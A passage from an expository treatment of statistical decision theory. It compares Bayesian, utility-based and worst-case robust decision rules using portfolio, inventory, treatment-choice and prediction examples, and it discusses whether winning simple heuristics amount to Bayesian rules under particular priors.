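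In the previous section's example of rare extreme weeks, the likelihood led to an order of 2.32 above the mean when 1.68 was enough. Using the loss with $\beta=1.5$ instead gives a fitted standard deviation of about 1.005 and an order of 1.65 above the mean. If demand were exactly normal, this loss would require about 19% more data to estimate the mean as accurately as the likelihood does. It also wouldn't help the shop that wrongly fixes its standard deviation at 1, because that shop already estimates the mean correctly.

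The analyst can go further and build the posterior from the utility of the decision itself. Lamoureux (2026), in *The Gibbs Posterior and Parametric Portfolio Choice*, does this for American shares. The investor starts with the market portfolio, which holds each share in proportion to the company's total value, and tilts it towards or away from six characteristics, such as size and recent returns. The parameters are the six tilts, and the prior is centred on no tilt. The posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{\lambda\bar U}$, where $\bar U$ is the average utility that the tilts would have earned over the previous 240 months. This method needs no model of returns. Herculano's factor strategies in the sixth section used a similar posterior.

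Unlike a likelihood, a utility function does not determine how strongly each observation should count. Multiplying utility by ten leaves the investor's preferences unchanged but alters the posterior, unless the investor also divides $\lambda$ by ten. Lamoureux therefore needs a rule for choosing $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 500, the posterior is almost the same as the prior, and when it is 100,000, using the posterior is close to picking the tilts that did best in the past. The rule sets $\lambda$ at the point beyond which raising it increases the posterior's fragility faster than its precision. For an investor with logarithmic utility, this gave 7,500 until the late 1990s and values between 4,000 and 6,250 afterwards.

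Each year, the investor updates the posterior and uses its mean to choose the next year's portfolio. The following table gives the certainty equivalents in per cent a month.

| Investor's risk aversion | Tilted, 1980–2000 | Market, 1980–2000 | Tilted, 2001–2024 | Market, 2001–2024 | Equal weights, 2001–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6.07 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 1.18 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
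| 3 | 3.14 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The tilts did extremely well until 2000. After that, only the most cautious investor beat the market, and only slightly. Investors probably could not have captured the early gains, since Lamoureux thinks the technology and regulations of the time made the strategies largely infeasible. The log investor also took large risks. Its monthly returns had a standard deviation of 16%, compared with 4% for the market.

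These results do not show how much the posterior contributed. A direct test would compare its tilts with tilts chosen by simple optimisation on the same months. Averaging the tilts did help in one respect, since the portfolio built from the posterior mean always had a higher certainty equivalent than portfolios drawn from the posterior had on average. One would expect this for a risk-averse investor, because averaging the tilts cancels some of the risk.

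With plenty of data, a utility-based posterior settles on the parameter value whose action earned the most. This makes it the hybrid rule of the previous section with a prior added, and it has the same disadvantage when a correct model is available. If demand is normal and the shop uses this method to choose its order size directly, its large-sample regret is about 1.9 times that of a shop that fits a normal distribution, because it learns mainly from the few weeks with the highest demand.

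The portfolio results also show a problem that none of these repairs solves. The repairs protect against a wrong model of a stable process, but the process itself seems to have changed after 2000. Lamoureux's rule reduced $\lambda$ for the log investor, which moved the portfolio closer to the market, but most of the 240 months of data behind each early decision still came from the period when the tilts had worked.

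## Do rules built for the worst case do better?

Robust rules do better when the model is wrong in a way that would cause large losses, and they usually do worse when it is right. Most of the repairs in the previous section still produce a single distribution for the next outcome, and the decision maker takes the best action under it. With a robust rule, the decision maker lists several models or priors and looks for an action with tolerable results under all of them. The results depend heavily on which models or priors are on the list.

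### One decision under two models

Suppose a firm can choose between three investments and has two models of the market. The table shows each investment's average payoff under each model, followed by its largest regret. The last two columns show its long-run average payoff if model 1 is true in 70% or 40% of such decisions.

| Investment | Model 1 | Model 2 | Largest regret | Model 1 true 70% of the time | Model 1 true 40% of the time |
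|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | −100 | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| Hedged | 40 | −10 | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin picks the safe investment, because its worst payoff, 0, is the highest of the three. Minimax regret picks the hedged one. A Bayesian who gives model 1 a probability of 0.7 picks the risky one. If 0.7 is right, the hedged investment earns 15 less than the risky one on average, and the safe one earns 40 less. If model 1 is true only 40% of the time, the Bayesian's risky investment loses 20 on average, while the hedged one gains 10.

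Write $U(a,\theta)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. The minimax regret rule is

$$\min_a\max_\theta\Big[\max_{a'}U(a',\theta)-U(a,\theta)\Big]$$

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme form of maximin in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker has a set $\Gamma$ of priors and chooses

$$\max_a\min_{\pi\in\Gamma}\int U(a,\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

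In the example, both the risky and the hedged investment look worst when model 1 has its lowest probability, so the firm acts like a Bayesian who believes that probability. It picks the risky investment if the lowest probability is above 0.6, the hedged one if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the safe one if it is below 0.2. A firm that is confident only that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9 would hedge. The decision depends entirely on the lower end of that range, and the rule provides no way to choose it.

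Maximin can also be far too cautious. It would still pick the safe investment if the hedged one lost a single cent under model 2. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) reports that work by Savage, Manski and Stoye found that guarding against the worst loss leads to trivial recommendations about whether to adopt a new treatment. This is one reason economists who study such choices tend to prefer rules based on regret.

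Regret has a different weakness: adding an option the firm would reject can change its decision. Suppose the firm could also bet against the market, losing 100 under model 1 and gaining 100 under model 2. The bet's largest regret is 200, so the firm would not take it. But the bet raises the best possible payoff under model 2 from 0 to 100, which raises the hedged investment's largest regret to 110 and leaves the safe investment's at 100, so the firm switches from hedged to safe. Adding the bet would not change a Bayesian's ranking of the original three investments.

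Splitting the money can help under minimax regret. In the original problem, putting one third into the risky investment and two thirds into the hedged one lowers the largest regret from 60 to 40. A Bayesian gains nothing by splitting, because a mixture's average payoff is never higher than that of the best investment in it.

### Penalties and neighbourhoods

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one model that the decision maker considers a good approximation, and let an imaginary opponent distort it at a price. Anderson and Cheng (2016), in *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Choices*, use this approach for investing. In general form, the decision maker solves

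$$\max_a\min_m\Big\{E\big[m\,U(a,\theta)\big]+\frac1\tau\,E\big[m\log m\big]\Big\}$$

Here $m$ is a set of nonnegative weights with an average of one, which makes some values of $\theta$ more probable and others less. The second term is the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distorted distribution from the original one, divided by $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ makes distortion cheaper. Solving the inner problem gives weights proportional to $e^{-\tau U(a,\theta)}$, and the decision maker then maximises

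$$-\frac1\tau\log E\big[e^{-\tau U(a,\theta)}\big]$$

In the example, with a starting probability of 0.7 for model 1, the firm picks the risky investment if $\tau$ is below about 0.0035, the hedged one up to about 0.12, and the safe one beyond that. The distortion is larger when more is at stake. At $\tau=0.01$, the firm evaluates the risky investment as if model 1 had a probability of 0.24, and the hedged one as if it had a probability of 0.59.

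Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The decision maker solves

$$\min_a\max_{Q\in\mathcal P}E_Q\big[\ell(a,y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal P$ is a set of distributions for the outcome $y$. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, trace the method to Gilboa and Schmeidler. They point out that someone still has to specify the set, and that the method alone does not determine how the set should change as new data arrive.

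A common choice is the set of all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\varepsilon$ of an estimated one. In the example, the firm switches from risky to hedged once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.023, the divergence of 0.6 from 0.7, and from hedged to safe once it exceeds 0.53. The firm can interpret these thresholds by comparing them with its evidence. If the 0.7 is a frequency from 20 past cases, 0.6 is about one standard error away and hedging looks sensible. With 2,000 cases, 0.6 is about ten standard errors away and hedging is harder to justify.

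*Investigations into the robustness of statistical decisions* (Watson, 2016) uses such neighbourhoods to check a finished Bayesian analysis. The analyst learns how a small change in the posterior would affect the expected loss and whether the recommended action is fragile, without having to commit to one neighbourhood size.

A set large enough to contain the true distribution usually contains many others. The shop in the eighth section assumed that demand had a standard deviation of 100 items when it was really 200. The true distribution has a divergence of 0.81 from the best-fitting model, so the set needs at least that radius to include it. But a set of that size also includes distributions with the assumed spread and a mean 127 items higher or lower. To guard against an error in the spread, the shop would also have to guard against large errors in the mean, which it can estimate well.

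### A worst case that does not call for caution

Robust rules are not always more cautious than Bayesian ones. In the monetary-policy problem from the third section, a central bank wants an outcome of 1 and its action $a$ produces $ba$, where the multiplier $b$ is uncertain. A Bayesian who gives equal probability to 0.5 and 1.5 chooses $a=0.8$.

Now suppose the bank only knows that $b$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and wants to minimise the largest squared miss. The largest overshoot is $1.5a-1$ and the largest undershoot is $1-0.5a$. The worst miss is smallest when these are equal, at $a=1$, which is also the action of a bank that ignores the uncertainty. The worst loss at $a=1$ is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the Bayesian action, though the average loss is higher if the two multipliers are equally likely. Minimax regret gives the same action, because a bank that knew $b$ could always hit the target.

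The bank that guards against the worst case gives equal weight to the risks of doing too much and doing too little, and here the two risks offset each other. They might not offset each other with a different range of multipliers or a different loss function.

### Evidence from portfolios

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, apply maxmin expected utility to investing. Their investor has many priors, which correspond to a confidence interval around the estimated average returns, and maximises utility under the worst of them. A conference version, *Portfolio selection with parameter uncertainty*, explains that in several special cases this rule moves the ordinary portfolio towards either cash or the lowest-variance portfolio.

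The case of cash takes only a few lines to derive. Use the notation of the fourth section and suppose the investor knows the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The investor considers every vector of means $\mu$ for which

$$(\mu-\hat\mu)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu)\le\varepsilon$$

For a portfolio whose return has standard deviation $s$, the worst of these vectors lowers the average return by $\sqrt\varepsilon\,s$. The best estimated return at that level of risk is $\hat h s$, where $\hat h$ is the estimated Sharpe ratio. The investor therefore maximises $(\hat h-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,s-\gamma s^2/2$, and the best weights are

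$$w=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{\hat h}\Big)\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu}{\gamma}$$

These are the plug-in weights multiplied by a number below one. If $\varepsilon$ comes from a 95% confidence region, the investor buys risky assets only when a standard test rejects the hypothesis that all the average excess returns are zero.

With 10 assets, 120 months of data and a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, an investor who prepares for the worst case within a 95% confidence region holds only cash in about three histories out of four. Holding 32% of the plug-in amount would be best on average, and a 50% region typically leads to about 20%. If the true ratio is 0.4, the 95% region typically leads to about a fifth of the plug-in amount, when two thirds would be best. The usual 95% level is therefore too cautious for this purpose, although it does prevent the plug-in rule's heavy losses.

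Garlappi and colleagues found that, on historical data, their portfolios were more stable over time than classical and Bayesian ones and had higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios. Scaling all the risky positions by a constant factor cannot change a Sharpe ratio, so the improvement must have come from holding the assets in different proportions or from investing less at the right times.

Anderson and Cheng's study helps show what the worst case adds, because it includes a Bayesian investor with and without it. Each period, the investor adds a new model to a list. Every model assumes that average returns and covariances have been constant since the model's starting date, and the investor weights the models by their posterior probabilities. This lets the investor discount old data when the market seems to have changed. The ordinary Bayesian investor maximises expected utility with a risk aversion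 of 1. The robust investor has the same beliefs but adds Hansen and Sargent's penalised worst case with $\tau=4$.

Anderson and Cheng tested both on 24 groups of American shares, using daily, weekly and monthly returns up to 2011. They also simulated 41 histories of 12,000 periods for each of two kinds of market, one where the distribution of returns never changed and one where average returns switched between regimes. The table gives medians, with certainty equivalents in per cent per period (a month in the monthly row, a day in the daily row).

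| Returns | Sharpe ratio: robust | Sharpe ratio: ordinary | Sharpe ratio: equal weights | Certainty equivalent: robust | Certainty equivalent: ordinary | Certainty equivalent: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.033 | 3.62 | −38.45 | 0.05 |
| Monthly | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.157 | 2.90 | −12.08 | 1.02 |
| Simulated, stable | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.031 | −0.89 | −40.35 | 0.03 |
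| Simulated, changing | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.040 | 0.65 | −36.28 | 0.04 |

The robust investor had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than an equally weighted portfolio on all 24 groups of daily returns. But much of this advantage came from averaging over starting dates, and planning for the worst case added little. The robust investor's Sharpe ratio was significantly higher than the ordinary investor's on nine groups, significantly lower on two, and statistically indistinguishable on the other 13.

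The certainty equivalents differ so much because the ordinary investor borrowed far too much. For small positions, the robust investor's formula nearly matches that of an ordinary investor with a risk aversion of $1+\tau$, or 5. On the daily industry data, the ordinary investor's published Sharpe ratio of 0.195 and certainty equivalent of −46.26% imply a standard deviation of about 118% a day. Dividing every position by five would have given a certainty equivalent of about 1.8%, compared with 2.01% for the robust investor. On shares grouped by size, it would have given about 3.4%, compared with 2.87%. So most of the benefit comes from making all the positions smaller, as it did for Kan and Zhou's rule.

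The worst-case rule improved the mix of assets when the investors could not sell short. The robust investor then had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio on 20 of the 24 groups, although the certainty equivalents were statistically indistinguishable on 22. None of these figures includes trading costs, and no real investor could earn several per cent a day after adjusting for risk.

In the simulated market with stable returns, the robust investor did worse than equal weights. Anderson and Cheng also have to ignore the uncertainty about each model's variances when the robust investor chooses a portfolio, because otherwise the investor would hold only cash for any positive $\tau$. That uncertainty makes extreme returns more probable under the Bayesian forecast, and with their priors it makes the penalised worst case of any risky position infinitely bad.

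### Putting a worst case around the posterior

Some rules keep the posterior and guard only against errors near it. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin give each parameter value its own set of distributions $\mathcal P_\theta$, find the worst case within each set, and average the results over the posterior:

$$\min_a\int\Big[\max_{Q\in\mathcal P_\theta}E_Q\,\ell(a,y)\Big]p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

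Unlikely parameter values therefore count for little, however bad they are. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) instead uses the posterior to build one set and takes the worst case over that set. It found this method more robust out of sample than earlier Bayesian versions of robust optimisation in a stock-ordering problem.

*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) describes two such sets. One contains every distribution $q$ close to the posterior predictive, and the other contains every $q$ whose average divergence from the model's distributions is small:

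$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q\,\Big\|\int p_\theta\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\Big)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\int\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\le\varepsilon$$

For a normal model with a known variance of 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the average divergence equals the divergence from the plug-in forecast plus $1/(2n)$. The set based on the average divergence is therefore centred on the plug-in forecast, while the other set is centred on the posterior predictive, which is slightly wider. With plenty of data the two are almost the same, for the reasons given in the third section.

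What such rules can achieve depends on whether they guard against errors in the posterior or in the likelihood. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the two. They let an opponent distort the posterior by up to $\varepsilon$ and the likelihood by up to $\delta$. For small distortions, measured by half the average squared change in relative probability, the worst-case cost is approximately

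$$E[\ell]+\sqrt{2\delta}\;E_\theta\big[\mathrm{sd}(\ell\mid\theta)\big]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sd}_\theta\big(E[\ell\mid\theta]\big)$$

The last term measures how much the expected cost varies across plausible parameter values, so it disappears as the posterior narrows to a point. The middle term remains, because it measures how much the cost varies even when the parameter is known.

Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who sets a price $p$. Demand is normal with a mean of $a+bp$ and a standard deviation of 3. Under the posterior, $a$ has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.75, while $b$ has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The slope is so uncertain that demand has a 42% chance of rising with the price. A Bayesian seller charges 5 dollars and expects revenue of 12.50.

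A price of 4 dollars lowers expected revenue only to 12.00, but it reduces sensitivity to the posterior by 36% and to the likelihood by 20%. The loss in revenue is small because expected revenue is flat near its peak, just as expected losses were flat near their minimum in the third section. If the seller learned $a$ and $b$ exactly, sensitivity to the posterior would fall to zero, but sensitivity to the likelihood at any given price would stay the same.

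Taking the worst case over the posterior gives limited protection against a wrong model. Van Oosten and Wang build a set of forecasts by distorting the posterior, and show that the set shrinks to a single forecast as the posterior concentrates, so the robust decision maker then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. They therefore add a separate Kullback–Leibler adjustment for misspecification.

The same applies to a simpler hybrid in *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity* (Bickel, 2017), which raises the loss to a power $\Delta$ before averaging it over the posterior. A power of 1 gives the Bayesian action, and as the power grows the action approaches the minimax one. Bickel suggests 2 as a moderate default. If the firm in the table measures loss by regret and gives model 1 a probability of 0.7, a power of 2 leads it to hedge. But for any fixed power, the action approaches the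 Bayesian one as the posterior narrows, even if the likelihood is wrong.

### When data cannot settle the payoff

Robust rules have a stronger case when no amount of data would reveal the best action. Suppose a trial shows that a treatment has an average benefit of 2 among volunteers. The benefit in the general population could differ by up to 5 in either direction, so it lies between −3 and 7. A larger trial would measure the benefit among volunteers more accurately, but it would not narrow the possible difference between volunteers and the general population.

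A Bayesian needs a prior for the difference between the two groups, and data from the trial never change it. Someone who thinks the difference is zero on average treats everyone, while someone who expects the population to benefit by 3 less than the volunteers treats nobody. They will still disagree however much trial data they collect.

Suppose a treatment's benefit could be as high as 7 or as low as −3. A maximin planner treats nobody, because treatment might do harm. Treating everyone risks a regret of 3 and treating nobody risks 7, so a minimax-regret planner who must choose between them treats everyone. If the planner can treat a random 70% of the population, the largest regret falls to 2.1, which is $7\times0.3$ if the benefit is 7 and $3\times0.7$ if it is −3. Treating 70% may be hard to justify to patients, but it gives the planner a chance to learn about the population.

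Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, divide the work between the two approaches. Let $P$ be the quantities the data can reveal and $\Theta(P)$ the values of the unknown benefit that are consistent with them. For each $P$, the planner finds the largest regret over $\Theta(P)$, then averages it over the posterior for $P$:

$$\min_a\int\Big[\max_{\theta\in\Theta(P)}\text{regret}(a,\theta)\Big]p(P\mid D)\,dP$$

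They prove that in large samples this is the best rule by their criterion, which takes the worst case over $\theta$ and an average over $P$. Plugging in one estimate of $P$ can do worse however large the sample is, unlike in the smooth problems of the third section, because the limits on $\theta$ often come from taking the highest or lowest of several estimates. Suppose two independent studies each estimate a lower limit of −1 on the benefit, with a standard error of 1. The plug-in lower limit is then −1. But under a flat prior, the higher of the two true limits has a posterior mean of about −0.44, so the plug-in planner overestimates the potential harm.

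Christensen and colleagues applied their rule to 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer it to young Germans in 2010. They assumed that the effects in two populations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the populations' characteristics. Their rule and the plug-in rule gave different recommendations for some groups. Much also depends on the chosen set, whose size is determined by the constant. An earlier study had used a constant of 0.025, but no effect was then consistent with all the estimates, so Christensen and colleagues raised it to 0.25.

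### Before or after the data

A Bayesian with one prior can plan a response to every possible data set in advance, or wait for the data and then minimise the posterior expected loss. The second section's proof shows that both lead to the same actions. With a set of priors $\Gamma$, the two procedures become

$$\min_\delta\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\int R(\theta,\delta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_a\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\int L(\theta,a)\,\pi(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

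and they can disagree. When planning ahead, the decision maker faces one worst prior for the whole plan. After the data arrive, the worst prior can be a different one for each data set.

*On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* (Augustin, 2003) gives an extreme case in which the set contains every prior. Updating each of them still leaves every possible opinion in the set, so the decision maker takes the same action whatever the data show. Someone estimating a coin's probability of heads from ten tosses would always answer one half, with a squared error of up to 0.25. Choosing an estimation rule before seeing the tosses, using the same set, gives the minimax estimate from the second section, whose expected squared error is 0.0144 for every coin.

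The disagreement can also arise with a much smaller set. In an example from Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, the true effect among a trial's volunteers is either 0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, and the estimate has a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population could be up to 1 higher or lower than among the volunteers. A planner who chooses a rule before seeing the estimate, to minimise the largest expected regret, treats everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative. A planner who waits for the estimate and then minimises the largest posterior expected regret treats 75% of people if it is positive and 25% if it is negative.

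The planner wants to abandon the original plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, which is called dynamic inconsistency. If the planner always switches, the largest expected regret, calculated before the data arrive, rises from 0.46 to 0.61. Committing to the original plan avoids this increase, but the planner must then take actions that look wrong by the same standard once the data are in.

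Updating a set can also be worse than ignoring the data. In *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, Cheng (2022) evaluates maximin decisions by their expected utility under the true process. In one example, a film service can recommend a standard film, which each user likes with probability 0.5, or a personalised one. If the personalised film is a good match, each user likes it with a probability between 0.6 and 1, which can vary between users. If it is a poor match, every user likes it with probability one third. Without data, the worst case for the personalised film is one third, so the service recommends the standard film.

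Suppose the match is poor and a third of past users liked the film. A common way to update the set of models is to keep only those that make the data most probable. The model of a poor match gives the data an average likelihood of 0.529 per user. But the probabilities can vary when the match is good, so one good-match model gives a probability of 1 to every user who liked the film and 0.6 to everyone else. Its average likelihood is 0.543. After 1,000 users, the data are more than 100 billion times as probable under this wrong model. The service then recommends the personalised film, expecting at least 60% of users to like it, although only a third do.

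Cheng proposes keeping only models whose average probability over past users agrees with the observed frequency. In the example, this leaves only the model of a poor match, and the service keeps recommending the standard film. Cheng proves that if the updated set still allows for the true process, a maximin choice between an uncertain option and one with a known payoff is at least as good as the choice made without data. This cannot be guaranteed for choices among arbitrary options if more than one model remains.

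## Is a winning simple rule a Bayesian rule in disguise?

Often some prior would have led a Bayesian to the same actions as the winning simple rule. Defenders of the Bayesian rule therefore blame its loss on the prior rather than the method. The stock-ordering problem in the fourth section fits this defence, since the best multiplier gives the same order as the Bayesian rule under the prior $1/\theta^2$. But a prior identified only after the rules have been compared can't help anyone choose between them beforehand, and some winning rules don't correspond to any prior.

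### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue that ignoring information is never the best solution, and that simple rules succeed because their rigidity works like a strong prior that happens to suit the environment. Their main examples are take-the-best, described in the sixth section, and tallying, which counts the cues for and against each option.

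Suppose someone must predict which of two football teams will win. Each cue, such as league position, is coded $+1$ if it favours the first team, $-1$ if it favours the second and 0 if the teams are equal on it. The prediction is a weighted sum of the cues. The person knows in advance which way each cue points, so the prior for each weight is the positive half of a normal distribution with scale $\eta$.

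Now let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, and write each weight as $w_i=\eta v_i$. The weighted sum becomes $\eta\sum_i x_iv_i$, which hardly changes with $v$ when $\eta$ is tiny. The data then can't distinguish one set of $v$ from another, so the posterior for $v$ is simply its prior, and

$$E\Big[\frac{w_i}{\eta}\,\Big|\,D\Big]\to\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.80$$

for every cue. All the cues get the same weight, which is tallying. As $\eta$ grows, the method instead approaches ordinary regression with the directions of the cues fixed.

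This extreme prior makes all the weights so small that we cannot tell from the data which are larger. Using it does not mean believing that the cues are equally useful, because under it there is a 59% probability that one of any two weights is more than twice the other.

Parpart and colleagues tested a range of values of $\eta$ on the 20 data sets from the 1999 comparison of simple rules. Intermediate values predicted best on new cases in every data set, whatever the size of the training sample. Regression with the directions built in also outperformed tallying. Simple rules beat regression only when regression had to learn the directions from the data and could get them wrong.

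These results are good evidence that tallying discards useful information, but weaker evidence that a Bayesian would have won, because Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior strengths by their accuracy on the test cases. Someone making real predictions has to choose a strength before seeing the test cases.

The equivalence is looser for take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues copy the outcome once for each cue, let every cue predict every copy, and penalise the weights that link a cue to another cue's copy. With an extreme penalty, each copy depends only on its own cue. The person then follows the copy whose prediction is largest in absolute value. This step reproduces take-the-best, but it is a separate assumption rather than a result of maximising expected utility.

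### The prior behind equal weights

A prior can also encode the belief that the cues matter equally. *Robust priors for regularized regression* centres the prior on the tallying weights instead of on zero, so a stronger prior pulls the estimates towards equal weights.

An investor who knows the covariances does best with equal proportions when each asset's average excess return is proportional to its covariance with the equally weighted portfolio. If a prior gives all its probability to such markets, equal proportions are the Bayesian choice, whatever the past returns.

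Few people would believe this exactly, but a rough version is enough. In the sixth section's example of two shares, suppose the true difference between their mean returns comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, in percentage points a month. With 200 months of data, the average losses, in hundredths of a percentage point a month, are

$$50s^2\ \text{ for equal weights}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 50s^2\cdot\frac{0.25}{s^2+0.25}\ \text{ for a Bayesian who knows } s$$

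In the earlier example, where $s$ was 0.5, the Bayesian's loss was half that of equal weights. If $s$ is 0.1, or 1.2 points a year, the Bayesian's loss is 0.48 and that of equal weights is 0.50. Equal weights are therefore nearly optimal for anyone who thinks the shares' mean returns are typically within a point or so a year of each other.

### Priors found after the contest

Under the conditions of the complete class theorem, every admissible rule matches some prior, so matching one is a weak recommendation. Jacob Steinhardt argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that the theorem only identifies "local optima", many of them terrible, and provides no way to find a good one.

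Some of the matching priors also make no sense as beliefs. The minimax estimate of a coin's bias adds $\sqrt n/2$ imaginary heads and as many imaginary tails, which is 1.58 of each for ten tosses and 5 of each for a hundred. A person who held the matching priors would have to become more confident that the coin is nearly fair just because they planned to toss it more often. In the stock-ordering problem, the matching prior depends on the units the shop uses to measure profit, although these contain no information about demand. The priors that reproduce inverse weighting depend on the survey's design, but Linero's argument about selection bias makes that dependence easier to defend.

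The James–Stein estimate is not the posterior mean under any prior. With ten means, it multiplies every observation by $1-8/\lVert X\rVert^2$. If the squared observations add up to 4, the multiplier is $-1$, so an observation of 0.5 gives an estimate of $-0.5$, and raising the observation slightly lowers the estimate. A posterior mean cannot behave this way, because for normal data with a variance of 1 it changes with the observation at a rate equal to the posterior variance, which is never negative.

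Yet this estimate dominates the flat-prior Bayesian one. A defender of Bayesian rules can reply that the estimate has an obvious flaw, since its multiplier can be negative, that setting the multiplier to zero in those cases gives a better rule, and that Strawderman's Bayesian estimates also dominate the flat-prior one. But James and Stein found their rule by other means before these improvements were made.

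### Small worlds

Savage, whose axioms are the usual justification for the Bayesian rule, did not think it applied everywhere. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a "small world". Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one they have to cross some bridges when they come to them.

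On Binmore's reading of Savage, a person reaches a prior by first imagining each possible course of events and asking what they would believe after it. These gut reactions usually conflict, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent. Bayes' rule then lets the person summarise the adjusted beliefs in a single prior. A person can do this for the eleven possible counts of heads in ten coin tosses, but nobody can do it for every possible ten-year history of the share market.

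This makes it harder to attribute a loss to the prior afterwards. An investor who loses to equal weights and then adopts a prior that favours them is not updating by Bayes' rule, which never replaces the prior. In a small world, the change would show that the investor had not finished the process Savage described. Binmore thinks such changes can be reasonable in a large world, where people encounter events they had never considered.

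Binmore also questions whether consistency should come first. Physicists keep using both quantum theory and relativity, which are inconsistent where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. But Binmore does not object to priors that have worked well in similar problems, or to using Bayesian decision theory in games, which are small worlds almost by definition.

Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replies to people who use this limit as a reason to prefer a rival theory, on which people decide by using narratives. Greco accuses them of a double standard, because they criticise probabilistic theories for failing in large worlds but praise their own for how it handles small ones. The same reply applies to simple rules. To split money equally, an investor must first list the assets, and they can leave out an important one whether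 or not they use a prior.

### The cost of thinking

Good, who proved the theorem on free evidence, accepted that full consistency takes too much work. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971) classifies Bayesians by eleven features, including whether they recognise "Type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility while allowing for the effort of theorising. Good recognised it and was willing to use non-Bayesian methods as long as they did not visibly contradict the axioms of probability.

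Suppose the investor with two shares has 100,000 dollars. If $s$ is 0.1, the Bayesian portfolio is worth about 19 cents a month more than equal weights, which hardly justifies an hour's thought. If $s$ is 0.5, it is worth 62.50 dollars a month more. An investor who uses equal weights to save effort has a Bayesian reason to do so, even without holding the prior that makes equal weights optimal.

But the investor needs some idea of $s$ to make this comparison. Working out whether further thought is worthwhile also takes thought, and Good's definition includes no rule for when to stop.

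Rough judgments can reduce the effort required. In *How Rational Should a Manager be?* (1962), Good advised managers to judge inequalities between probabilities and between utilities. For the firm with three investments in the previous section, knowing that the first model's probability is above 0.6 is enough to show that the risky investment is best.

Good also used what he called the device of imaginary results, in which one invents some data, judges what one would believe after seeing them, and works back to the prior. Suppose one share had beaten the other by one percentage point a month for ten years. An investor who would then expect a future difference of only 0.1 points a month has, in effect, a prior with $s$ of about 0.2. This exercise takes a minute and is a small part of the process Savage described.

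### Checking the model from outside the posterior

A loss can refute a prior only if someone is able to reject that prior. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that this step lies outside Bayesian updating. They compare the statistician to an employer who can't fully supervise an employee, the "Bayesian agent". The agent is an idealised reasoner who is certain that some parameter value in the model is exactly true, while the statistician is quite sure that none is and has to find out whether the error matters.

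They simulate new data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. The shop in the earlier example assumed a standard deviation of 1 when demand really had a standard deviation of 2. After ten weeks, its records would typically have a standard deviation of about 2. Only about one in 25,000 simulated records would vary that much, so the shop would know that something was wrong without thinking of a rival model.

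Gelman and Shalizi give an example from American elections. They first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data and the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

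They treat the prior as a testable assumption too. In their view, its main role is to make estimates less sensitive to noise, and it need not match anyone's beliefs. A check can also use information that drops out of the posterior. In the two-group survey of the seventh section, comparing the recorded outcomes of people with high and low recording probabilities would have exposed the Bayesian's error.

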